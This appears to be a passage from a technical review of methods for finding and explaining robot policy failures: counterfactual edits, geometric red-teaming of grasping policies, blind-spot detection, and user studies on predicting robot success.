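Xu and colleagues get the true outcome of the altered actions by running them in a simulator or on a real robot and recording the result. They start from a successful demonstration, keep everything up to a chosen moment, such as the grasp, and change the actions after it, for example by loosening the grip, tilting the wrist or letting go too early. They apply each type of change at several levels of severity. They then train the world model on its original data plus the altered runs, including those that still succeed. The added runs provide examples of the same scene ending differently depending on what the robot does, which the proof showed were missing.

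After this training, the share of failing LIBERO-Goal sequences with a high value fell from 80% to between 30% and 43%, depending on the training run. In the main run, the AUC for distinguishing success from failure rose from 0.495, which is no better than guessing, to 0.743. The model also rejected 38% of successful sequences, up from 31%. The benefit was smaller on two groups of tasks that contributed no altered runs, and on LIBERO-10 the AUC stayed near 0.5.

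The kind of failure used in training mattered. With 140 failures of each kind and the same amount of training, altered demonstrations separated the values of successful and failing sequences by 0.124 on average. Fresh failures by a policy separated them by only 0.014, because they lowered the values of both. Measuring only optimism would have made the fresh failures look helpful too, because the share of failing sequences with a high value fell by 12 points. The two sets also differed in the types and timing of the failures, so shared starting actions may not fully explain the gap.

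Xu and colleagues repeated the test with Ctrl-World on a real Franka arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down. They checked whether the predicted images for 30 failing sequences looked more like a recorded success or a recorded failure. After extra training on successes alone, 27 looked like successes, compared with 10 when the training included the altered demonstrations. This image comparison somewhat overstates how often the model wrongly predicts success. When three people judged videos of 15 of the failing sequences, they saw success in 8 before the altered demonstrations were added and in none afterward, whereas the image comparison gave 13 and 6.

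These repairs vary what the robot does in a fixed scene, while a boundary test turns the bottle or moves the cup and lets the policy respond. A model that correctly predicts that a loose grip drops the cup may still fail to predict that a bottle at −80° is harder to grasp than one at −60°. Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-World on the boundary pairs, and Xu and colleagues have repaired a version of it for LIBERO. Running the repaired version on the 60 LIBERO pairs would show whether training on altered actions also helps a model place a failure boundary.

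## Finding the smallest change that would have altered the outcome

WorldFailBench found its boundaries by changing one property of one object in equal steps until the success rate dropped. To find the smallest change that makes a working robot fail, an engineer has to search over all the factors at once. After a failure, the engineer has the opposite problem of finding the smallest change that would have made the robot succeed.

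Both are optimisation problems. For a robot that works at setting θ₀, the task is to find the setting θ that

minimises d(θ, θ₀) subject to p(θ) < c,

where d is a distance between settings and c is the success rate below which a setting counts as a failure. If the robot fails at θ₀, the condition becomes p(θ) ≥ c.

### How many degrees are worth a centimetre?

Suppose the arm reliably picks up the mug when the table is at 75 cm and the handle faces the gripper. With c = 0.5, three changes are each just enough to cause failure: lowering the table by 10 cm, turning the mug by 40°, or repainting the tabletop three shades darker on a paint card. Which is smallest depends on how many degrees or shades we treat as equal to one centimetre.

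| One centimetre counts as much as | Lower the table 10 cm | Turn the mug 40° | Darken by 3 shades | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2° or 0.1 shades | 10 | 20 | 30 | Table height |
| 8° or 0.1 shades | 10 | 5 | 30 | Orientation |
| 2° or 0.5 shades | 10 | 20 | 6 | Colour |

Which change is smallest also depends on how the tester combines changes to different settings. Suppose the arm fails if the table is 10 cm lower, if the mug is turned by 40°, or if the table is 6 cm lower and the mug is turned by 20°. If one centimetre counts as much as 4°, the first two changes each have length 10. The third has length 6 + 5 = 11 if the tester adds the parts, but √(6² + 5²) ≈ 7.8 if the tester uses straight-line distance, which makes it the smallest of the three.

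Factors without a numerical scale, such as table colour, need a convention for measuring how much they change. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) adds up the differences in the numerical factors, then adds 1 for every other factor that changes. Under this rule, swapping a white table for a black one counts as much as a one-centimetre change in height if the tester enters heights in centimetres, but only as much as a one-millimetre change if they enter them in millimetres.

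One reasonable way to measure the size of a change is to divide it by how much that factor usually varies. If table heights have a standard deviation of 5 cm across kitchens and mug angles have one of 60°, lowering the table by 10 cm is a change of 2 standard deviations, and turning the mug by 40° is a change of 0.67. The turned mug is the smaller change, and the robot will also meet it far more often. To use this measure, the tester has to know something about how kitchens vary, as they do when estimating the overall risk.

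Even with an agreed distance, the smallest change that causes failure is hard to measure exactly because it lies at the failure boundary, where the success rate is almost exactly c. With c = 0.5 and twenty trials, the 95% interval lies entirely below 0.5 only if the policy succeeds five times or fewer, so the tester has to go some way past the boundary to be sure of a failure.

### Bending objects until the robot drops them

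Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, search over the shapes of objects. They look for the lowest success rate among shape changes of an acceptable size, rather than the smallest change that causes failure.

A computer model of an object is a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. The tester marks some of the triangles' corners as handles, which the search may move, and others as anchors, which should stay where they are. Each triangle also has a 3 × 3 matrix that describes how it stretches and turns. Writing J for all these matrices together, a program finds the corner positions V that minimise

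‖LV − ∇ᵀAJ‖² + λ‖KV − T‖².

L, ∇ and A come from the original mesh. The first term is small when the triangles stretch and turn as J specifies. In the second term, K selects the anchors, T gives their required positions, and λ sets how firmly they are held. The program then adjusts J in small steps until the handles are close to their target positions. This spreads the change over the surrounding surface, so pulling on a handle bends the object instead of leaving a spike.

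A person can choose the handles, or a vision-language model can pick them from 25 numbered points on pictures of the object. The model's instructions give first priority to shapes that resemble real objects and second priority to shapes likely to trouble a grasping robot. The search then repeats three steps:

1. In each of ten candidate shapes, it moves a random half of the handles by random amounts.
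2. It runs the policy on each shape in a simulator.
3. It keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates and copies them to form the next ten.

After ten rounds, the search returns the worst shape it has found. For grasping, each shape gets 64 attempts from random starting positions, which adds up to about 6,400 attempts per object.

To keep the changes small, the tester can limit how far the handles move on average. If M handles move by distances ‖d₁‖ to ‖d_M‖, the limit is

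(1/M) × Σ‖dᵢ‖ ≤ τ.

Suppose three handles move by 2, 4 and 9 mm, for an average of 5 mm, and τ is 3 mm. The program multiplies every movement by 3/5, giving 1.2, 2.4 and 5.4 mm. Goel and colleagues call this average a smoothness score, but it measures how far the handles move, not how smooth the result is. The average would also be 3 mm if one handle moved 9 mm and the other two stayed still.

For the grasping test, they used Contact-GraspNet, a network that proposes grasps from depth images, and 22 household objects that it could already hold in at least 25% of attempts. The robot lifted each object and shook it sideways, and the attempt failed if the object slipped. They also tested a policy that opens drawers and two that insert a plug into a socket, one of which receives three-dimensional points from depth cameras. The table shows the average drop relative to the original performance,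 so a 76.3% drop would lower a success rate from 80% to 19%.

| Task | Handles chosen by the model | Handles chosen by a person | With the limit on movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping 22 objects | 76.3% | 63.4% | 58.3% |
| Opening a drawer | 61.9% | 98.9% | 44.7% |
| Inserting a plug, without cameras | 67.4% | 74.0% | 60.9% |
| Inserting a plug, with cameras | 77.7% | 71.7% | 43.4% |

The limited search caused most of the drop in grasping performance that the unlimited search did, with far less distortion. A measure of surface complexity rose by 0.002 instead of 0.041, so the shapes from the unlimited search were far from the smallest harmful changes. Bending the shapes by randomly moving the handles the model had chosen, without the step-by-step search, still caused an average drop of 65.1%.

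These grasping figures are somewhat exaggerated, because the program reports the lowest of about 100 measured success rates, and each rate comes from only 64 attempts. If bending made no difference and an object's true rate were 80%, the lowest of 100 independent measurements would still be around 67%, an apparent drop of 16%. For an object with a true rate of 25%, the apparent drop would be about half.

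The tests on real robots avoid this bias because they use fresh attempts. Goel and colleagues printed two of the bent plugs in plastic and tried each 40 times. Success fell from 90% with the normal plug to 22.5% and 55% with the bent ones, close to the 25% and 45% in simulation. A bent mustard bottle lowered grasping success from 80% to 30%, and a bent screwdriver lowered it from 90% to 35%, with 20 attempts each. They also printed the normal bottle and screwdriver, so the plastic doesn't explain the difference. These drops are too large to be due to chance, so the tests are unusually direct evidence that a failure found in a simulator also occurs on a real arm.

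A plug could be too bent for any policy to insert, in which case the search would have found a bad plug instead of a weakness in the policy. Further training rules this out for the two printed plugs, because after training on them in simulation, the policy inserted the real ones in 90% and 82.5% of attempts. Its simulated success rate with the normal plug fell from 96% to 87.5% after training on the first bent one, although Goel and colleagues describe this performance as preserved. They tested each retrained policy only on the normal plug and the bent plug it was trained on, so we don't know whether it could insert one bent slightly differently.

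To look for the smallest harmful change, a tester could lower τ step by step until the search no longer finds a failure. The last failure found would give an upper limit on the size of the smallest harmful change. Smaller changes might still cause failures that the search missed, because it tries only about 100 shapes in a space of 15 dimensions (five handles, each free to move in three directions).

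### Editing a failed scene until it works

*Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control* (Smith and Ramamoorthy, 2020) edits the camera image of a failed scene to turn the failure into a success. A two-armed PR2 robot had to move one gripper across a table, from object to object, until it reached a red cube. The controller allowed a move only if the next object was within a fixed distance, and in the failed scene the last gap was too wide.

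They trained a neural network to alter the image while keeping a weighted sum of three penalties low:

0.8 × (change to the image) + 0.1 × (how unrealistic it looks) + 0.1 × (how far the gripper stops from its target).

A second network, which learns to distinguish altered images from real ones, supplies the middle penalty. The last penalty has to change smoothly with the image so that training can adjust the pixels in the right direction. The controller, written by hand from standard image-processing steps, lacked this smoothness, so Smith and Ramamoorthy trained another network to imitate it.

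The altered image showed a green cube in the gap. When the experimenters put a real green cube there and ran the controller again, the gripper reached the red cube. The rerun was necessary because an image that changes the outcome for an imitation of the controller might not change it for the controller itself.

Adding a cube came out as the smallest change partly because the network measured change in pixels. If all changed pixels count equally, adding a cube w pixels wide changes about w² of them. Sliding the red cube sideways by s pixels, up to its own width, changes about 2ws, because it uncovers a strip of table on one side and covers one on the other. Moving the cube is the smaller change only if s is less than half its width. But a person at the table might find it easier to push the red cube 10 cm than to fetch a green one.

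The PR2's controller follows a simple rule, so an engineer could have found the same fix by measuring. Smith and Ramamoorthy also tried a learned controller, which predicts the path of a simulated four-wheeled Husky robot from overhead images. In one scene, the edit replaced one barrier with two that had a gap between them. The predicted path moved closer to the requested one but didn't match it. They attribute this to the realism penalty, since no training image had a barrier on only one side of the passage.

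They propose using the size of the required edit to measure robustness, and compared three controllers trained with different obstacles. Random noise in the image affected all three about equally, but the controller that had never seen an obstacle needed the largest edits to change its path as requested. The measure does identify a controller that ignores obstacles, but small edits don't show that a controller is robust, because one that swerved at every mark on the floor would need only tiny edits.

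### Adjusting the controller or the ramp

An engineer can often fix a failure by changing either the surroundings or the robot. *Attainment Regions in Feature-Parameter Space for High-Level Debugging in Autonomous Robots* (Smith and Ramamoorthy, 2021) puts both in one model but can search for changes to each separately. The Husky robot had to climb a ramp with a slope of up to 30°, with or without a sheet of synthetic ice. Its controller had three adjustable gains, which set how strongly it corrected errors in wheel speed.

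A Gaussian process, fitted to more than 400 simulated climbs with different combinations of slope, ice and controller gains, predicts the success rate for any combination. The attainment region is the set of combinations with a predicted success rate of at least 0.8. For a combination outside the region, a program searches for the nearest point inside it. The result is an adjustment to the controller if the program may change only the gains, or an instruction for whoever maintains the ramp if it may change only the slope and the ice.

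On the real robot, the program estimated from a camera image that the ramp was icy and had a slope of 13.5°. The model predicted a success rate of 52% with the main gain at 0.05 and 80% at 0.5. With the new gains, the robot climbed the ramp in all three trials. A 52% success rate would still produce three successes in a row 14% of the time, so the trials are encouraging but don't establish an improvement.

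For a 22° ramp with ice, the program suggested lowering the slope to 8°. With the slope fixed, it changed the ice value from 1 to 0.53, which Smith and Ramamoorthy interpret as removing the ice. They don't report a physical test of either change. The value 0.53 is also hard to interpret, since every simulated ramp either had ice or didn't.

Which change counts as smallest also depends on the units. The program measures slope in degrees and ice from 0 to 1, so lowering the ramp by 14° has length 14 and removing all the ice has length 1. A search that can change either setting would therefore nearly always remove the ice.

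Smith and Ramamoorthy suggest that a change to the surroundings can show that a failure had causes outside the robot's responsibility. But if the robot would also have climbed the icy ramp with a different gain, showing that it would have succeeded without the ice doesn't clear the controller of blame.

### Reconstructing one failed episode

Gaussian processes and success rates describe how a robot usually performs. To construct a strict counterfactual about one failure, we infer the hidden conditions from the recording, change one thing, and replay the episode in a model. Suppose the recording of Tuesday's failure shows the mug slipping out of the gripper as the arm lifts it.

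If each of the gripper's two fingers presses with 10 N and the friction coefficient is μ, friction can support a weight of up to 20μ newtons. At least two explanations fit the recording. The mug may have been empty but wet, with a mass of 0.3 kg and μ = 0.1, or it may have been dry but full of sand, with a mass of 1 kg and μ = 0.4.

| | Empty, wet mug | Full, dry mug |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2.9 N | 9.8 N |
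| Supported by a 10 N grip, as on Tuesday | 2 N, slips | 8 N, slips |
| Supported by a 20 N grip | 4 N, holds | 16 N, holds |
| 10 N grip, but with the mug empty | Slips | Holds |

A firmer grip would have saved the mug under either explanation, so the tester can conclude this without knowing which one is right. Whether emptying the mug would have helped depends on the explanation. A force sensor in the wrist could show which is right, because the mug would have pulled on the gripper with about 2 N under one explanation and 8 N under the other.

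Yang and colleagues designed WhatIf to carry out these steps with a learned model. From the record of an action and its result, one network infers the physics of the scene and the random disturbance. WhatIf then replaces the action, works out which objects would touch, and predicts the result under the same physics and disturbance. To reduce the effect of errors in the model, it adds the predicted difference between the two actions' results to the observed result. Suppose a push moved a block 5 cm, but the model predicts 3 cm for that push and 7 cm for a harder one. WhatIf then predicts 5 + (7 − 3) = 9 cm for the harder push.

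WhatIf keeps the inferred physics for another attempt but draws a new disturbance. If the robot failed on Tuesday because the mug was full of sand, the mug will still be heavy on Wednesday, so its inferred mass helps predict what will happen in other settings. Someone knocking the table could also explain Tuesday's failure, but knowing that would help little in predicting the next attempt.

Yang and colleagues use two simple models to prove that recorded outcomes don't determine the answer to a strict counterfactual. In the first, two actions both move an object by the same random amount U. In the second, one action moves it by U and the other by −U. Because U and −U are equally likely, each action produces the same spread of results in both models. But switching actions would have made no difference in the first model, while in the second it would have moved the object the same distance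 in the opposite direction.

WhatIf's training includes a consistency check in which the model predicts the result of a different action, infers the hidden conditions from that prediction, and then has to recover the original result. This catches some mistakes, but both of the simple models would pass, because working backwards gives the correct U in each. Choosing between them requires knowledge of the physics or paired runs in a simulator.

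Once WhatIf has inferred the conditions, it can estimate whether the robot could have done better. Its measure of this is the regret,

R = max over a of E[J(a) − J(a₀)],

where J is the score, a₀ is the sequence of actions that the robot carried out, and E averages over the hidden conditions that fit the recording. R can't be negative, because a₀ is one of the candidates. If R is zero, no other sequence would have scored better on average, and Yang and colleagues class the failure as one that no action could have avoided. Tuesday's failure has positive regret because a grip of 20 N would have held the mug.

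If J is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the regret after a failure is the highest chance of success that any single alternative had. Suppose two explanations are equally likely, and gripping the rim would have worked under one and gripping the handle under the other. The regret is then 0.5, even though under each explanation some action would have succeeded. If J is a more detailed score, positive regret may mean only that the robot could have failed less badly.

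If regret is zero, someone assessing a kitchen has reason to change the kitchen or the hardware instead of retraining the policy. But regret depends on which actions the model includes, so Tuesday's failure may look unavoidable if the model leaves out grips above 10 N. Yang and colleagues plan to use a simulator to check how often the suggested actions would have prevented failures, but they report no results.

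### Changing past actions or the policy

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, also change past actions, but they don't need to infer the hidden conditions because their simulator can repeat every chance event. After a crash on a simulated motorway, their program searches for alternatives to the car's last five actions that would have prevented the crash if the other cars had behaved exactly as they did. It favors alternatives that change few actions and would also work if the other cars behaved differently.

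The program found a fix for 89% of 247 crashes, changing an average of 1.5 of the five actions. The fixes avoided a crash in 85% of simulations where the other cars behaved differently, so a fix for one episode does not always work in another.

In a second task, growing a tomato plant, the program found a fix for all 62 failures, but its reported score for other weather is 0.0, which would mean that every fix worked only in the weather that had occurred. The score may be an error, since Gajcin and Dusparic say the plants often died because the agent harvested too late, and harvesting earlier should help in most weather.

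A better sequence of actions doesn't tell an engineer how to make the policy choose it. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, change the policy itself with a method called COUNTERPOL. It looks for a policy π that minimises

|J(π) − R| + k × KL(π₀‖π).

Here J(π) is the policy's average score, R is the score the user asks for, and k sets how strongly to penalise changes. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the original policy π₀ and the new policy π choose their actions. If π₀ chooses left and right equally often in some state and π chooses left 80% of the time, the divergence there is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22.

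In one of five simulated tasks, a policy for landing a spacecraft scored 50 on average. When Deshmukh and colleagues asked for a score of 150, the new policy came down more evenly and braked before landing. When they asked for lower scores, the resulting policies fell too fast and landed outside the target area.

The new policy may not be the one closest to the original π₀ among those with the requested score. The penalty for moving away from π₀ can stop the program from reaching that score, so after every few updates the program replaces π₀ with the current policy. This keeps each stage close to the previous one but doesn't limit the total change. If R is the highest possible score, the method is equivalent to a standard way of training policies, as Deshmukh and colleagues prove, so the "smallest change" is just the result of more training.

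### Impossible changes, isolated failures and competing fixes

A change can be small by the chosen measure but impossible to make. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a car that would have avoided a crash if it had been in the left lane, where there was already another vehicle. Restricting the search to actions the car could have taken excludes that change.

It is harder to say which bent objects are possible. Goel and colleagues rely on the anchors, the limit on movement and the vision-language model's judgment to keep shapes realistic. They left out an extra step that used an image generator for the same purpose. On a USB plug, that step distorted the connector about 60 times as much as the simpler method did, although anchors were supposed to hold the connector in place. It would be useful to ask people who handle bottles and screwdrivers whether they would expect to come across any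 shaped like the printed ones.

It is also hard to tell from the nearest failure how large the failure region is. Elashkin and Grumberg found something similar in a trained agent that drives a taxi around a small grid. In one state the agent picks up a passenger, and in another it drives south. In both, moving the taxi one cell is enough to change the agent's choice. But the connected set of states in which the agent makes the same choice contains 3 states in the first case and 125 in the second. Picking up a passenger is right only where the passenger is waiting, while driving south is right in many situations.

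Their program checks states in order of distance from the starting one, so they can be sure that no smaller change would alter the choice. This search is practical in a small grid but not for the shape of a bottle. Their results also concern single choices, not whether an episode succeeds.

In the mug example, tables exactly 74 cm high might have an edge that catches the gripper, while the arm works at every height from 66 to 73 cm. The nearest failure is then 1 cm from nominal conditions but affects very few kitchens. To decide whether it matters, an engineer needs to know the size of the failure region and the share of kitchens inside it.

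When several changes are about equally small, reporting only one can make it look like the cause of the failure. ACTER returns an average of 2.4 fixes per crash, so one user can choose to slow down and another to change lanes.

Even a correct fix may not help people understand the failure. Gajcin and Dusparic showed 60 people examples of a car crashing. One group saw complete fixes, and the other saw only which action to change. On new crashes, the group that had seen complete fixes identified the right action in 42.6% of cases, compared with 42.2% for the other group, and found a replacement that worked in 17.0%, compared with 18.5%. Although they were no better at either task, they were more confident that they understood how the car behaved.

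## Helping people predict where a policy will fail

The person who decides whether a robot goes into a kitchen rarely runs the searches for failures. They see a few videos, a success rate or a list of failures, and have to guess how the robot will behave in other situations. An explanation can make them more confident without improving their judgment, as Gajcin and Dusparic's corrected crashes did. A better test than confidence is whether the explanation helps people predict more accurately what the policy will do in conditions they haven't seen.

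### Ten videos from the wrong room

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this kind. Their agent had learned to reach a goal in a simulated grid of four connected rooms. It had learned to do this from the top-left room and usually failed when it started elsewhere. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, watched ten videos of the agent and answered ten questions about how it would behave from new starting positions.

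One group watched videos of ordinary attempts from the usual room, picked at random. Another saw attempts containing "critical states", the moments when the policy most strongly preferred one action. The last group saw attempts that began all over the grid.

In the behaviour task, participants saw the agent in a new position and chose which of three videos showed what it would do next. One of the wrong videos always showed it reaching the goal, and the other showed it failing in a visibly different way. Other participants did the outcome task, in which they only had to say whether the agent would reach the goal.

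| Videos watched | Behaviour task | Participants | Outcome task | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random attempts | 4% correct | 10 | 63% correct | 19 |
| Critical states | 15% correct | 10 | 64% correct | 17 |
| Varied starting positions | 36% correct | 10 | 69% correct | 21 |

Guessing would score 33% in the behaviour task, so a score of 4% means the videos misled people. Viewers who had seen the agent succeed repeatedly probably chose the video in which it succeeded, and anyone who always did that would score zero. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

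Nothing in the familiar footage contradicts that assumption. An agent that always starts in the same room takes nearly the same path each time, so none of the videos show the room where the test begins. Picking out critical moments doesn't help, because those moments come from the same attempts. In the mug example, a hundred videos of the arm at a 75 cm table would look the same whether or not it could also work at a 65 cm table.

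To get more varied footage, Frost and colleagues paused the agent at a random moment and had a second program, the exploration policy, steer it somewhere new. They then returned control to the agent and filmed what happened next. Because the agent travels to each new position, viewers see only situations that it can reach. For the same reason, the method can vary only what the agent can change. A robot arm can push a mug to a new place or turn it round, but it can't lower the table or dim the lamp, so the tester has to change those in the simulator or the room. The exploration policy in this study was also written by hand for a simple grid, so the results don't show how well a learned one would work.

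In the behaviour task, the group with varied footage scored significantly higher than the others (p < 0.05, one-sided), but barely above chance. Individual scores would show whether most people in the group were guessing, or whether about a third understood the agent and the rest still expected it to succeed.

The groups did not differ significantly on the outcome task. Even if all the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the six-point lead over random footage would run from about −3 to +15 points, so a useful benefit remains possible. The task used two agents, each able to reach the goal from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always answered "it will fail" would have scored 75%, higher than any group's score.

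A tester who can film the agent from every room can also count how often it succeeds there, so they wouldn't need a viewer to predict the outcome. People can contribute more when the answer depends on what they want from the robot.

### Saying which changes should not matter

Suppose a robot fetches ceramic mugs reliably but crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner can't easily tell from the crash alone whether the glass, the table or the mug's position caused it. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, asked five people to identify the causes of such failures in a simulator, and none did better than chance.

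Their remedy is a counterfactual demonstration. The owner first shows the robot the right movements once. A program then edits the scene, changing colours and shapes or removing objects, and runs the policy in each version. It looks for the edit that changes the fewest properties while satisfying

|aₜ − hₜ| < ε at every step t,

where aₜ is the policy's action, hₜ is the owner's and ε is a small tolerance. The owner might then see the robot succeed in the same room with a ceramic mug, and has to say whether the material should matter. If it shouldn't, the program copies the owner's demonstration into scenes with other materials and trains the policy on them.

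Like the searches for a smallest change, this one depends on how the program counts changes. But the owner can reject an unhelpful answer, such as that the robot would have succeeded with a red cup when they had asked for the blue one.

Peng and colleagues tested the idea with 20 people, who each worked through 12 tasks across three simulated environments, giving 240 responses. Participants watched each failure, named its cause, and then answered again after seeing the counterfactual demonstration. Their second answers were significantly more accurate in every environment (p < 0.001), with the largest gain in a tabletop simulator with 29 shapes and 81 colours. The improvement is hardly surprising, because the edited scene differs from the failed one only in the properties that the program has identified, so participants just had to spot the difference.

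Participants found it harder to judge whether the difference should matter. When the request depended on the changed property, they correctly rejected the edited version 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Accepting it by mistake would train the robot to ignore something its owner cares about, so it might bring any cup when asked for the blue one.

The experimenters supplied the demonstrations, and the program needed a list of the properties that might vary. Participants answered questions only about failures they had just watched. Someone who learns that glass is the problem could presumably predict trouble with a glass bowl, but the study didn't test this.

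### Situations that look the same to the policy

People can also notice things that a policy can't. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that learned in a simulator without emergency vehicles. The car can't tell an ambulance from a big white car, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. More training in the same simulator wouldn't help, because the car would still respond to both in the same way.

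They call an observation o a blind spot if the policy's action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks like o. One objection from a human supervisor therefore establishes a blind spot, but approvals can't rule one out, however many there are. If one in fifty of the "big white cars" is an ambulance, ten checks will all miss the ambulances about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82).

To map blind spots, a program collects a supervisor's judgments, estimates how unreliable they are, and trains a classifier to predict the risk of a blind spot for observations nobody has judged. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the policy can detect, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

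The supervisor can judge the agent's actions directly or do the task themselves. In the second case, the program treats any difference between the supervisor's actions and the agent's as a possible mistake. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared these methods in a game where the agent catches falling fruit but can't distinguish good fruit from bad. Another program played the supervisor. The table gives F1 scores for observations without labels. A strict supervisor accepts only the best action, and a lenient one objects only to serious mistakes.

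| Source of the labels | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the agent's action in random situations | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Correcting the agent as it plays | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Comparing actions in random situations | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Comparing actions while the supervisor plays | 0.48 | 0.27 |

Labels from random situations produced much better maps than labels from actual play. A good player avoids bad fruit, so a demonstration contains few situations where the agent would go wrong. A supervisor who corrects the agent early also keeps it out of the worst situations. Frost and colleagues' viewers had the same problem, because an agent that is doing well seldom reaches situations where it would fail.

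Such a map could help with the factors RoboART failed on. If a mug full of sand once slipped from the gripper, the map could mark similar-looking mugs as risky, and the robot could ask for help before lifting one. In the game, agents that asked for help at predicted blind spots earned more than agents that never asked, and they did not ask all the time. But the simulated supervisor did not get tired or make mistakes, as a real one would.

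### Typed questions and simulated answers

A buyer with a specific worry may prefer to ask about it directly. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system that answers typed questions about a trained controller. For what-if questions, it runs a simulation and explains the result. They tested it on a standard control problem in which two pumps keep the water in four tanks at chosen levels.

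The system accepts three kinds of what-if question. A user can ask what would have happened with a particular pump voltage, with a more cautious or aggressive style of control, or with a different controller altogether. For a change of style, it adjusts the original actions aₜ by the rule

a′ₜ = a′ₜ₋₁ + α(aₜ − a′ₜ₋₁),

where α below 1 makes the control more cautious. If the original controller raises a pump from 4 to 6 volts at once and α is 0.3, the new voltages are 4.6, 5.0, 5.3 and so on.

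A language model, GPT-4.1, classifies the user's questions by type. It classified 97.5% of 90 test questions correctly with a few worked examples in its instructions and 96.6% without any. The smallest model tested scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. Most mistakes involved requests, such as keeping the same action, that could reasonably fit several types. Kim and colleagues wrote the test questions, and a plant operator's questions might be vaguer.

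The system is more likely to fail on a question about a different controller, because it has to write new code. Kim and colleagues tried ten such requests, repeated the experiment seven times and allowed up to ten attempts per request. Some programs crashed because they used lists of numbers with the wrong shape or called functions that didn't exist. Without a second model to suggest corrections, the system often repeated the same error until it ran out of attempts. Adding the second model reduced both the failures and the number of attempts.

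If the code crashes, the user at least knows there is no answer. It is worse when the code runs but simulates the wrong thing. For example, one user asked for a pump to be set to its maximum whenever the water level was low, but the program didn't always do this. Another language model checks for such errors, but if it misses one, the user gets a confident explanation of a controller they didn't ask about.

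All these questions are about what would happen if the controller acted differently in the same surroundings. *TalkToAgent* has no function for questions about different surroundings, such as "What if the table were 10 cm lower?" Adding one looks simple wherever a simulator can vary the table height, but the answers would be only as accurate as the simulator. Kim and colleagues also didn't test whether asking questions helps users predict the controller's behaviour.

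### People and recorded robot trials

*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did test people's predictions, using recordings of real robot arms. The study analysed answers from 101 of the 112 people recruited online. The 16 household tasks came from published trials of OpenVLA and two other policies.

Before each video, participants saw some combination of four facts: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely failure, and the success rate and a typical failure on a similar task. The estimates were actually the measured results for the task, so they were more accurate than a robot could be expected to produce. Participants then said how confident they were that the robot would succeed, and watched an attempt chosen at random so that the chance of seeing a success matched the measured success rate.

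Every kind of information made people feel better informed, but only the estimated success rate made their predictions more accurate. With it, they were right 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded in 66% of the original trials on average, so always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate. Predicting success whenever the displayed estimate was above 50% would have been right about 76% of the time.

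The comparison is a little unfair to the participants because Sheidlower and colleagues didn't ask for a yes-or-no prediction and counted a neutral answer about confidence as a prediction of failure. But there are other signs of overconfidence. When participants were most confident of success, the average displayed estimate was only about 76%.

A description of a likely failure may be useful even if it doesn't help people predict whether the robot will fail. Someone who knows that the arm tends to drop things can keep it away from fragile dishes. Most participants rated these descriptions useful, and several wanted to know how the robot performs in different surroundings. In a second study, 14 people watched a real arm put soup cans on a shelf. Some of them also wanted to know about different surroundings, and one worried about damage to a tiled floor.

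Training people to understand a policy has not easily solved the problem either. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught 39 people how two simulated robots move around a grid, then asked them to predict the robots' paths in new layouts. Some had to explain their reasoning during practice, and others also had to correct a wrong path. Neither exercise had a statistically significant effect, immediately or a day later. The abstract suggests the exercises helped people remember the policy, but this is based on trends among the 30 people who returned the next day, in groups of 8 to 12.

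### From better predictions to better decisions

None of these experiments measured whether anyone made a better decision about installing a robot. Sheidlower and colleagues came closest, by asking whether participants would be comfortable with the robot doing the task at home. Higher success rates made people more comfortable, while descriptions of failures had no such effect. But participants were only rating a statement about an imaginary robot in an online survey, so they faced no consequences if it failed.

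*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people making real choices as they used a navigation robot for three weeks. They learned to anticipate its movements, for example recognising that small corrections after a stop meant it was looking for a way round an obstacle. Some left more to the robot over time. One participant wanted to act independently at first, but by the second week was delegating to it in noisy, crowded places. Familiarity and trust also grew over those weeks, so better prediction may not explain the change in their behaviour. Delegating more is an improvement only if the robot handles those situations well.

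Better predictions change a buyer's decision only when they move the buyer's estimate across the threshold for buying. Suppose a buyer wants the arm to pick up the mug at least 80% of the time. If a video lowers their estimate for the 65 cm table from 50% to the true 20%, they still refuse, as they would have before. If it lowers their estimate for the 70 cm table from 85% to the true 65%, they decide not to buy. An average accuracy score wouldn't show that the second correction, though smaller, prevented a bad purchase.

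To measure the effect on decisions, researchers could show people who buy or install robots the same set of kitchens and randomly assign each person one kind of explanation. Each person would decide whether to install the robot, refuse it or pay for more tests. The researchers would then run the robot in every kitchen to measure the consequences of any mistakes. One group should receive only a measured success rate for each kitchen, because Sheidlower and colleagues' participants would have predicted better by following that number than by using their own judgment.
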